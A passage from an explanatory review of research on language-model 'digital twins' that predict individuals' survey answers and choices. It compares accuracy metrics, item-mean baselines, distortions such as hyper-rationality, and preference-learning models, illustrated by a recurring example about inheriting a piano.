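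Each twin was GPT-4.1 with all 500 of the person's earlier answers in the prompt, about 128,000 characters. The researchers compared the twins with random answers, GPT-4.1 with no information about the person, and GPT-4.1 with only 14 demographic facts about the person.

| What the predictor had | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
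| GPT-4.1, no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, all 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The researchers calculated each correlation across people, one outcome at a time. The average correlation of 0.197 is weak. Even the model without personal data has a correlation slightly above zero, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

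The full record added only 0.002 to the accuracy of the demographic twins, which could easily be chance. It did raise the correlation, which is possible because twins can rank two people correctly while missing both of their answers by a point. Accuracy in this study therefore mostly measures how well GPT-4.1 predicts people in general. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same when models estimated people's personality scores from their writing. In many set-ups, the estimates stayed close to what the models would have predicted for anyone, with GPT-4 the most convincing exception.

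Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, models from DeepSeek and Google (including Gemini 3 Pro), and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. None did better overall than plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Centaur, a model that other researchers fine-tuned on millions of choices from psychology experiments, did worse.

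The record may partly explain why the twins don't predict better. To test this, the researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, separately on each of 106 outcomes. Unlike the twins, XGBoost could learn from other participants' real answers to the question it was predicting. Even when trained on the full records of 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the 500 answers probably contain limited information about how someone will answer a new question, at least in a form that either kind of program can use.

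The twins had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, yet their correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, and their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75. This is an advantage when nobody else has been asked the question, such as whether Ana would accept her grandmother's piano, because there are no other people's answers to train on.

The twins' correlations were higher on questions about reasoning, technology, conflict and personality than on questions about politics or questions where one answer makes a person look good. Descriptive results suggest that the twins tend to give the flattering answer when there is one.

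### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways their twins differ from people. Two more recent tests used newer models, so they help show which of these differences are likely to last. One is Park and colleagues' revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The other is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the respondents to three Pew surveys.

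Pew's estimates missed the real percentages by 12 points on average across nearly 300 questions. This average measures errors about the population, not about individuals. If Ana's twin wrongly says yes and her cousin's twin wrongly says no, the two mistakes cancel and the percentage is still correct. Even a small average error would not have shown that any one twin resembled its person, but the pattern of misses is informative.

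*Insufficient individuation* means that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. Full twins also answered more like GPT-4.1 with no personal data than like the people they stood for. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed from the model's by 0.175 on average and from their person's by 0.252. In Pew's test, nearly half the questions had at least one option that no simulated respondent chose. For instance, 11% of Americans said abortion should be illegal in all cases, but no simulated respondent did.

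Richer data and a newer model seem to reduce this problem. Park and colleagues found that demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person they represented only 61% of the time. Twins given both the interview and the questionnaire agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. It isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to Peng and colleagues' questions. Park and colleagues' twins were given the person's other answers to the same survey they were predicting, which makes the task easier than predicting answers in a new study.

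When twins depart from the model's default, they may follow a stereotype. Peng and colleagues' full twins differed from the demographic twins by only 0.132, about half as much as they differed from the real people, even though the full twins had hundreds of other answers to draw on. Stereotyping can also distort the results for a whole group. In Pew's simulated public, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when the real share was 43%, and 86% of Democrats (including independents who lean Democratic) called billionaires bad for the country, when the real share was 45%. Many Democrats don't mind billionaires, but a twin built on such a model could easily get their answers wrong.

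Park and colleagues tested the same tendency by checking whether a twin agreed more with its person or with a prediction from five demographic facts. Twins built from people's short descriptions of themselves agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Twins built from the interview and questionnaire agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. Part of such a gap can arise because some groups repeat their own answers less consistently than others. In Park and colleagues' data, participants' consistency varied by 3.5 points between education groups, while accuracy varied by 2.7 points for the twins with the richest data and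 by 6.9 points for demographic twins. The 6.9-point gap is larger than differences in consistency could explain.

Peng and colleagues use *ideological bias* broadly, for any general outlook in the twins' answers. Compared with people's answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and less objection to hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. Toubia and colleagues had already found a political form of this bias with GPT-4.1-mini. About 45% of the participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins gave answers opposing them.

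The direction of this bias is hard to predict. Pew's simulation underestimated how many Americans accept face coverings on immigration officers (17%, against an actual 38%) but overestimated approval of President Trump (46%, against 34%). GPT-5.1, which Pew tested on some of the questions, made the public look too extreme, while Claude Opus 4.6 made it look too moderate. With Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average.

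*Hyper-rationality* means that twins answer factual questions correctly too often and make choices that are too sensible. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the GPT-4.1-mini twins correctly answered 54. In Pew's test, 98% of simulated respondents correctly identified which right on a list the First Amendment protects, compared with 52% of real people. Real people were also about four times as likely to choose "not sure" when it was an option.

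This distortion affects decisions as well as facts. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. An assistant that relied on the twins' answers would have accepted the vaccine for nearly everyone who had refused it. A twin with this tendency would probably turn down a piano that Ana can't play and has no room for, even if Ana would take it.

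Twins show some human errors, but possibly because their training data describes those errors. For example, people tend to stay with whatever option is already in place, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not at all in a new one. This is a reason to distrust tests based on famous experiments, including some in Twin-2K-500.

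Hyper-rationality is also the distortion that better data has reduced least. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, some of which Peng and colleagues had also measured. Adding the interview and questionnaire to the prompt reduced seven of them by 46% to 64% compared with demographic twins, but did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games.

One of the other seven concerns how much twins' answers shift when the question changes. Park and colleagues' five experiments gave different people different versions of the same task, for example to see whether someone's intentions affect how much others blame them. In the typical experiment, demographic twins exaggerated the difference between versions by a factor of 8.2, and even the twins with the richest data exaggerated it by a factor of 4.9. Part of the exaggeration arises because researchers measure the difference relative to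 how much answers vary, and the twins' answers vary too little. It is still a problem for predicting how Ana's answer would change between the plane and the front room, because her twin may get the direction right but make the change much too large.

### Attempts to improve the twins

One approach is to give the model only the parts of a person's record that are relevant to the question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tests this on the Twin-2K-500 data with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Its method identifies what an answer might depend on, then searches the person's other answers for relevant evidence and gives the model that evidence instead of the whole record. For a question about a risky investment, it might select the person's answers about gambles and savings. On 600 test cases, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 57.3% to 62.3% when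 compared with people's answers in one round, and from 55.8% to 62.6% when compared with their answers in the other. These gains are larger than any from Toubia and colleagues' changes to the prompt, but a small model may have more trouble than a large one finding the relevant answers by itself.

Matching the data to the task may also help. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) built twins from interviews with people who also rated advertising mailers and ranked claims about products. With gpt-5-mini, twins given the full interview predicted the ratings and rankings better than twins given only demographics. But when people answered in their own words, the full-interview twins' replies were no closer to the real ones than the demographics-only twins' replies, and in one group they were slightly further away. With both gpt-5-mini and Google's Gemini,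 the twins were also more deliberate than the people they represented, which seems related to hyper-rationality.

Park and colleagues got the best score so far on their survey by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, on other participants' interviews and questionnaires and their answers to the target questions. The fine-tuned model got 75.2% of a new person's answers right, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for the participants themselves. It also reduced the typical distortion by 69%, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 prompted with the same kind of data.

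Much of that gain may depend on having other people's answers to the same question. A model can be trained this way for a survey that a thousand people have already taken, but not for a question nobody has answered. On the economic games, the fine-tuned model's error of 0.24 was lower than that of any prompted twin, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so the low error overstates how well it did.

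## How much of a prediction is about the individual

A system can predict people's answers well without knowing anything about them. Suppose 70% of people would accept a grandmother's piano. An assistant that predicts yes for everyone is right 70% of the time. If it instead asked a stranger and predicted that Ana would give the same answer, it would be right only 58% of the time. The stranger and Ana would both say yes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both say no 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Copying does worse because the stranger's answer depends on their own tastes and mood, which have nothing to do with Ana.

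The same arithmetic explains why twins that are too alike can still score well. If 700 of a thousand real people would accept the piano and 300 would decline, a thousand twins could match that split exactly but have the refusals assigned at random. They would then be right about 58% of the time. If all thousand twins accepted, they would show none of the real disagreement but be right 70% of the time.

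Scores also depend on which questions are asked. If 99% of people would refuse to give a dealer their passport, a system that always gives the popular answer is right for 99% of them. A high average over many questions may mean only that most people agreed on most of them.

### Choosing between whole lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between a model and a stranger in choices between life stories. Americans read about two complete lives at a time, each described in three to five paragraphs, and chose which they would prefer for themselves. One sample story follows a folk singer from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers started with 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. The analysis covers 29,748 choices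 by 2,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, instructed only to answer as an adult American.

GPT-5.4's choice was a better guide to a person's choice than another person's was. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (0.36).

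To find out why, the researchers showed people one of their pairs again about four weeks later. People chose the same life 74% of the time. From this figure and the 61%, the researchers estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time, and that without this noise an average pair would split 80–20. The noise narrows the split to 71–29, so a system that always picked the more popular life would be right about 71% of the time, a little more often than GPT-5.4 was. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered at once and in 92% when it reasoned first, though both estimates are uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

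GPT-5.4's answers also partly reflected how people in general weigh one part of a life against another. The researchers used the choices to work out how much income each of the 28 stories, with its particular family, career and hobbies, was worth. When the model answered at once, its valuations closely tracked the human ones (r² = 0.84). Its valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were both within 50% of the human figures. The human results were unpublished when the model was tested, so it can't have memorised them.

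The model made these predictions without any information about who was choosing. When the researchers added each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight questions about attitudes, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for immediate answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The attitude questions were relevant; one asked how important it was to the person to live a long life. The model changed many of its choices in response, but overall the new choices matched people's answers about as well as the old ones. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal a specific individual's preferences.

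Knowing the individual would improve predictions a good deal, if a model could do it. The study assumes that 70% of answers follow the person's settled preference and the other 30% are random, with half of those matching the preference by luck. A predictor that knew everyone's settled preference would therefore be right about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for always picking the popular life. Using the person's own earlier choice as the prediction would be right only 74% of the time, because that choice was partly random too.

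### Four parts of an answer

When people answer on a scale, we can separate what a model knows about people from what it knows about one person by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The general tendency is how far this person's answers usually lie above or below average. The person-by-item signal is the part of the answer that is particular to this person on this question and would recur if someone asked them again. Noise is the part that would not recur.

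Suppose Ana and two friends, Ben and Carla, rate from 0 to 10 how much they would want to keep a piano, a broken watch and a bookcase. The table shows what each person's average answer would be if they were asked many times, so that the noise cancels out. Each sum lists the item mean, the general tendency and the person-by-item signal, in that order.

| | Piano | Watch | Bookcase |
|---|---|---|---|
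| Item mean | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Ana (tendency +1) | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 |
| Ben (tendency −1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Carla (tendency 0) | 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 |

Ana likes keeping things slightly more than her friends do, which adds one point to each of her answers. But her feelings about the piano and the bookcase differ by much more than that. If she happened to give the piano an 8 one day instead of her usual 7, the extra point would be noise.

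A predictor that gives everyone the item mean is off by about 1.6 points on average here. That is a score of 84% under the accuracy formula for Twin-2K-500, even though the predictor makes the same predictions for Ana and Ben. It can also have a high correlation across one person's questions. Its predictions of 4, 6 and 5 have a correlation of 0.87 with Carla's answers of 3, 6 and 6, because Carla, like most people, prefers the watch to the piano. The predictor gets no credit for correlation across people on a single question, because it makes the same prediction for all three.

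### Scoring only the deviations

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measure what is left once the item mean is gone. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtract the human item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction:

d = answer − item mean

d̂ = prediction − item mean

They then calculate the correlation between d and d̂ across all person-question pairs and square it. The result, *de-meaned R²*, is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions can account for. Because it is based on a correlation, it doesn't fall when a model makes all its deviations too small by the same factor, so twins that are too alike can still score well.

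A predictor that gives everyone the item mean has a d̂ of zero for every answer and explains nothing. A predictor that used only the three friends' general tendencies would score 21%. It would do well on some questions, but its prediction of 6 for Ana's bookcase would be further from her real answer of 3 than the item mean is.

No predictor can explain 100% of the variance in real people's deviations, because nobody can predict noise. To find the highest possible score, researchers ask the same people the same questions twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of deviations. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the stable part of the deviations can make the two sets agree, so the correlation equals the stable share of the variance. This share, called the retest ceiling, is 0.612 in Twin-2K-500, so the best possible predictor would explain 61.2% of the variance.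 A person's own earlier answer explains only 0.612² = 37%, because it contains noise as well.

### Most of the stable part belongs to particular questions

The Twin-2K-500 figure comes from 49 questions with ordered answers, which participants answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the 61.2 points that are stable, 54.8 are person-by-item signal and 6.4 are general tendency. The other 38.8 points are noise. People in this survey therefore differ mostly in how they respond to particular questions, and a twin that learned only that Ana tends to give high ratings could not score above 6.4%.

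The twins that Toubia and colleagues built from GPT-4.1-mini score 5.28%. Ahn and colleagues also estimate that these twins recover about a third (32%) of the stable general tendency but only a tenth of the stable person-by-item signal. A person's earlier answers to the same questions recover 88% and 58%, respectively. The twins never saw those earlier answers, and no system could see one when predicting the answer to an unasked question. Still, the 58% shows that the person-by-item signal is large and persists from one month to the next.

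Most of the tenth comes from a few questions about people's own political views. On ten questions where people gave their own views on a policy, such as whether they would support it, the twins account for 13.4 of the 55.7 points of stable person-by-item variance. When the same people estimated how much of the public supported each policy, the twins account for 1.5 of 33.9 points. On the remaining 29 questions, which come from experiments on judgment, they account for 0.4 of 49.7 points. The persona included the person's party and political ideology, which gave the model an obvious basis for predicting their views on policy. The model had less relevant information for most other questions.

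The same thing happened with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, when it predicted four attitudes of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters. Its predictions explained 21% of the variance in deviations on political ideology and 19% on party identification, but only 5% on interest in politics and 0.05% on patriotism. If Ana's assistant predicted her vote well, we would still know little about how well it could predict her decision on the piano.

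### The average answer beats the twins

Most studies of digital twins don't include a predictor that uses the average answer. Ahn and colleagues added such a predictor to four datasets. For each participant, it predicts the mean of the other participants' answers to the same question, so it uses no information about that person.

The four datasets are Twin-2K-500, the later studies by Peng and colleagues, the ANES data, and SocSci210, which combines 210 social-science studies. The model tested on SocSci210 was Socrates, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of those studies. The accuracy figures for SocSci210 come from the other 40.

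| Data and model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

The item mean is more accurate than the model in all four datasets, by between one and three percentage points. The accuracy measure differs slightly across datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A model can capture some differences between individuals and still be less accurate than the item mean, because any error in its estimate of the average affects its predictions for everyone who answers.

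The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because a language model can estimate an item mean even when no one has answered the question and there is no data to calculate one from. Across 133 of Peng and colleagues' questions, GPT-4.1's average predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages and missed them by an average of 8.6 points out of 100. An estimate like this may be the best anyone has for a question as particular as Ana's, but it describes what people in general would do with a grandmother's piano, and Ana might do something else.

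A twin that has been right about Ana before is not much more likely to be right about her next time. In Peng and colleagues' data, only 5% of the variation in the size of the twins' errors came from some people being consistently easier to predict than others, and another 10% came from some questions being easier. The remaining 85% depended on the combination of person and question or on chance, so an assistant would learn little from its average record with Ana about how reliable it is on a question about the piano.

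### Adding information about the person

The twins' predictions do contain some information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues tested this by giving each person in Peng and colleagues' studies the predictions of another participant's twin, chosen at random from the same study, and recalculating the score. Across 10,000 repetitions, the highest score was 0.036%, compared with 4.44% when each person was matched with their own twin.

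GPT-4.1's score rises as the persona gets longer. It scores 0.10% with no persona, 2.19% with 14 demographic facts, 2.50% with a summary of the person's traits, and 4.44% with their full record of 500 answers. Demographics alone therefore give about half of the final score, and a prediction based on them is more about people like Ana than about Ana herself. Even the full record leaves most of the stable variation unexplained.

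Ridge regression, a simpler method, scores higher with the same record. It predicts an answer as a weighted sum of facts about the person and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. Ahn and colleagues trained a separate regression for each question, using other participants' records and their answers to that question. This method scored 9.00% on Peng and colleagues' studies, about twice GPT-4.1's score, and 15.35% on Twin-2K-500, about three times GPT-4.1-mini's. Like XGBoost in Peng and colleagues' test, it could learn from other people's answers which facts mattered for each question.

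Fine-tuning can give a language model the same advantage, but the benefit may not extend to new questions. One version of Socrates scored 7.57% on the 170 studies in its training data and 0.73% on the 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training on any of them, scored 1.50% and 1.77% respectively. A second version of Socrates, trained to prefer real answers to wrong ones, dropped less, from 3.65% to 1.83%, but was only negligibly better than GPT-4o-mini on the new studies. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model may have the same weakness.

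Fine-tuning on the participants' own earlier surveys did not help either. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 2.31%, down from 4.44%. Fine-tuning did make the twins' answers to a typical question vary more, from 63% to 93% as much as people's. But the differences between twins corresponded less to the differences between the people they represented, so a realistic amount of disagreement among twins is not evidence that each twin resembles its person. The twins also got worse at estimating averages, typically missing by 20.3 points instead of 8.6.

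### Why two tests of the same twins disagreed

Toubia and colleagues reported that their twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Peng and colleagues built twins of the same people with a larger model and found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the people's real ones. These results are compatible, although the first sounds much better than the second.

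Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first test as closely as they could. In this version, the twins reached 89.0% of people's consistency. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone, which requires no knowledge of any individual participant, reached 92.6%. Peng and colleagues' correlation compares different people's answers to the same question, so knowing the average answer can't improve it.

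A correlation of 0.20 explains about 4% of the variance, and the 0.232 that Peng and colleagues got after turning off the model's randomness explains 5.4%. The de-meaned R² for Toubia and colleagues' twins is 5.28%. The calculations differ in detail, but both sets of twins seem to contain about the same small amount of information about individuals.

It is harder to tell how much Park and colleagues' interview twins capture about the individual. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of that study reported a much higher correlation than theirs, but calculated it across each participant's questions, as in Carla's case. Park and colleagues' headline figure of about 87% of people's consistency has the same weakness as Toubia and colleagues' 88%. However, the richest interview twins predicted personality better than guessing the average did.

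Few researchers have made the comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers that proposed or tested language models as stand-ins for people. Of the 52 that supported the idea and had data, only six scored predictions separately for each person over several questions, and none of the six reported how accurate the item mean would have been. The 77 papers aren't a random sample of the field, but they include the best-known work on digital twins.

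### What the low scores leave open

The figure of a tenth is specific to these questions. On the Twin-2K-500 items, GPT-4.1-mini scored 14.30% on five-point items, which include the policy questions, and 0.94% on items with a slider from 0 to 100. The twins would have scored higher on a survey with more political questions. All the scores come from survey answers and experimental tasks, where participants have little reason to think for long. A decision about a grandmother's house might be more stable than a rating on a slider, or it might depend more on when the person was asked.

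The ceiling is less certain for Peng and colleagues' studies, because participants answered those questions only once. Ahn and colleagues took the retest correlation of 0.612 from Twin-2K-500. With that value, the person-by-item share is 47.8 points, and the twins recover 9% of it. If people were less consistent on the newer questions, with a retest correlation of 0.4, the share would be 26.6 points and the twins would still recover only about 16% of it.

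The models are old too, with GPT-3 dating from 2020 and GPT-4.1 from 2025. Newer models did not do better in the comparisons that exist. With the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.19% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, against 3.05% for GPT-4.1 at its usual level of randomness. But Ahn and colleagues did not score any model released in 2026, such as the Claude Opus 5.5 that Park and colleagues used.

A low score could mean either that the record lacks the information that would distinguish Ana from other people on a question, or that the model fails to use information that is there. Ahn and colleagues say that their comparison of the policy questions with the others doesn't show which explanation is right. But the ridge regression reached 15.35% on Twin-2K-500 from the same people's records, so those records contain at least that much distinguishing information, and GPT-4.1-mini used only about a third of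 it.

Nobody knows what explains the gap between 15.35% and the ceiling of 61.2%. Some of the missing signal may lie in combinations of facts that a weighted sum can't represent, or in what participants wrote in their own words, which the regression left out. It's also possible that 500 answers about personality, reasoning and money don't include the facts that matter, just as a thorough psychological profile of Ana might never mention her grandmother.

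## Which facts about a person help, and what to ask next

A fact about someone helps predict their answer to a question only if people who differ on that fact tend to answer differently. Ana's age is a fairly good guide to whether she has started saving for retirement, but a poor guide to whether she would take a piano. One story about what she kept when an aunt died might help more with the piano question than her age, her income and a full set of personality scores.

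Researchers can collect demographics in a minute or two and an interview in an hour or two. They can use digital traces, the records people leave online, without asking the person anything. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) cites work in which personas built from these traces, or from years of someone's public comments, did better than ordinary persona prompts. This is plausible for subjects the person has discussed online, because they have in effect already answered many questions on those subjects.

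### Demographics and earlier answers

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of twin for people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. One was given seven demographic facts about the person, and the other also had about 175 of their answers to a European survey on health, work, money and social life. The researchers used Qwen 3 14B, a model small enough to run on their own machines, because the survey's privacy rules didn't allow cloud services. They tested the twins on 15 held-out questions, five of them about retirement and money.

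They also trained a random forest, a conventional program that averages many decision trees, on other respondents' answers to each question. For three of the questions, the results include correlations between predicted and real answers:

| Question | Demographics | Demographics and survey answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to live to a given age? | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
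| How likely are you to work full-time after 63? | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| How satisfied are you with your life? | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Age, income and employment status were among the seven facts, yet they hardly helped the model predict who expected to work past 63. The survey answers helped more, but the random forest predicted better than the model, which suggests that the model left much of the information in those answers unused.

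The paper's main measure compares groups, using roughly the share of the twins' answers that would have to change for their overall distribution to match the real one. This share averaged 42% for the demographic twins and 28% for those given survey answers. Adding the survey answers brought the distribution closer to the real one on 12 of the 15 questions.

These gains are larger than those in Peng and colleagues' studies, where adding 500 earlier answers to demographics helped little. This is probably because Garzón and colleagues removed only the question they were testing and left the answers to closely related questions in the prompt. A model predicting how someone rates their own health could read how often that person felt full of energy. An assistant would have the same advantage if Ana had once told it what she did with her aunt's furniture.

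### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, tested how well a model can predict a person's answers to one questionnaire from their answers to another. They used the people in Twin-2K-500 and three models that anyone can download. A model read a person's answers to one questionnaire, such as one on empathy, and filled in a different one as that person. They ran 139 such pairings, with 40 people in each.

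For every pairing, the researchers calculated how strongly the two scores were correlated among real people and among simulated ones. The models reproduced the real pattern well, with the simulated and real correlations across pairings correlating at 0.70 to 0.73, depending on the model. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found a close match when models read 816 people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire, a standard measure of five broad personality traits, and filled in nine other scales.

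But Lee and Wang's models did much worse on individuals. The average correlation between simulated scores and the real people's scores was only 0.15 to 0.21. A model that reproduces exactly how two traits go together in the population can still predict Ana's score on one poorly from her score on the other, because most traits are only loosely related. In the 75 of 139 pairings that matched questionnaires on fairly distant subjects, the real correlation was never above 0.37. Even at 0.37, a straight-line prediction would explain only 14% of the variance.

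Lee and Wang then gave one of the models, Llama 3.1, a person's answers to fourteen questionnaires at once. The average correlation rose to 0.42. Yet for ten of the thirteen traits they could compare, the best single questionnaire did better than all fourteen together. On a conscientiousness scale, the fourteen gave 0.817 and the best one gave 0.827, because its questions were nearly the same as the scale's. Nobody would know in advance which questionnaire would do best, and with 40 people per test, some will have come out best by chance. Still, the other thirteen questionnaires added a lot of information without improving the predictions for most of these traits.

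The trait closest to Ana's decision may be consumer minimalism, a preference for owning few things. All fourteen questionnaires together predicted it with a correlation of 0.21, which explains about 4% of the variance.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes a more direct test of relevance, in which DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted Big Five traits from different parts of a person's record. Its scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.81 with only the strongly related features (correlations above 0.5), and from 0.19 to 0.42 with only the weakly related ones (below 0.3). The full record gave scores of 0.46 to 0.79, so adding everything else to the strongly related features made little difference.

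### What people reveal in interviews

Researchers at St Petersburg State University and two partner institutes interviewed 645 people, who also took psychological tests covering 38 measures of personality, values, moral and social attitudes, and views on possessions. Five language models read the interviews and predicted each person's test answers. According to CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, the models were best at predicting religiosity and extraversion, which people show fairly directly in how they talk about themselves. Hidden anxiety, pleasure-seeking and ideas about fairness were harder to predict.

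The models also overestimated people's kindness and honesty, and underestimated their narcissism, manipulativeness, psychopathy and materialism. For some measures, a shorter, more relevant excerpt from the interview gave better predictions than a longer one. CNews gives no accuracy figures, so even the traits the models predicted best may not have been predicted very well.

Extraversion isn't always easy to detect. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) reports that three different methods, including prompting GPT-4.1 Mini, had consistent difficulty with both extraversion and agreeableness. The interviews may explain part of the disagreement, because a trait can show only if the conversation gives the person a chance to show it. The St Petersburg group had earlier built an AI interviewer that works through 54 main questions on subjects such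 as family, values, work and health, so a religious person would have several chances to mention their religion (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, *The AI interviewer*, 2026). *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2026) goes further by designing the interview with the methods psychologists use to develop personality scales. The resulting simulations varied more like real people and predicted some personality-related behaviour.

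Su and colleagues tested whether an AI could predict people's decisions rather than their traits. They had 46 adults type answers to an AI interviewer for about an hour and then respond to 25 dilemmas, such as everyday versions of the trolley problem. GPT-5 scored 40.0% after reading the whole interview and 39.2% when it knew nothing about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%.

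To find out why the interviews didn't help, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 search each one for anything relevant to 17 of the dilemmas, without seeing what the person had chosen. It found something relevant in 52% of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's real choice 35% of the time, while guessing the most common answer would have been right 48% of the time.

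Claude also examined the 453 wrong predictions on these dilemmas, this time knowing the real answers. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. A second model, from OpenAI, put the share at about 90%, though no human checked either model's judgments. In 31 cases, GPT-5 had cited the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. It tended to expect people to follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation when they had been more pragmatic. This resembles the idealisation in the St Petersburg study.

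Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews did improve predictions of survey answers, probably because they touched on the questions more directly. About one in ten survey answers came up in the interviews, whereas Su and colleagues' participants explicitly mentioned the kind of situation in a dilemma in only 9 of the 782 combinations, or about one in ninety. With 46 participants, Su and colleagues can't rule out a benefit of up to about three percentage points. But an hour's talk could plausibly fail to help. Ana might accurately describe herself as sentimental and practical, and the assistant still wouldn't know which she would put first when the two conflicted.

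### Learning from a person's choices

Ana's past choices do show which consideration won, at least on those occasions. The usual way to learn from choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each option a utility u and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

If the utilities are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, they pick A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they pick A 88% of the time. To fit the model, a program searches for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

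Developers use this model to train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them. They usually combine everyone's choices first, for example by majority vote, according to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025). In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one, so a shared reward model gives the two replies about the same score and satisfies neither user.

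Fitting a separate model to each person would avoid this but would take far too many answers. *LoRe* (2025) offers a compromise. It uses many people's choices to learn a small number of shared dimensions, then gives each person a weight for every dimension. When a new user arrives, the dimensions stay fixed and the program learns only that user's weights, which takes a few examples. With K dimensions, the chance of choosing A over B is

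P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K)))

where d₁ is how much more of the first dimension A has than B, and w₁ is how much this person cares about it.

Suppose people decide whether to keep something based only on its family history f and its bulk b. Letting it go has a utility of 0, and keeping it has a utility of w_f × f − w_b × b. The watch has f = 2 and b = 0, the bookcase has f = 0 and b = 1, and the piano has f = 3 and b = 2. If Ana would keep the watch 88% of the time, its utility is 2, so w_f = 1. If she would keep the bookcase 27% of the time, its utility is −1, so w_b = 1. The piano's utility is then 3 − 2 = 1, and the model gives a 73% chance that she would accept it. Her friend Ben has weights of 0.5 for family history and 2 for bulk, so the same piano has a utility of 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 for him, and the chance that he would accept it is about 8%.

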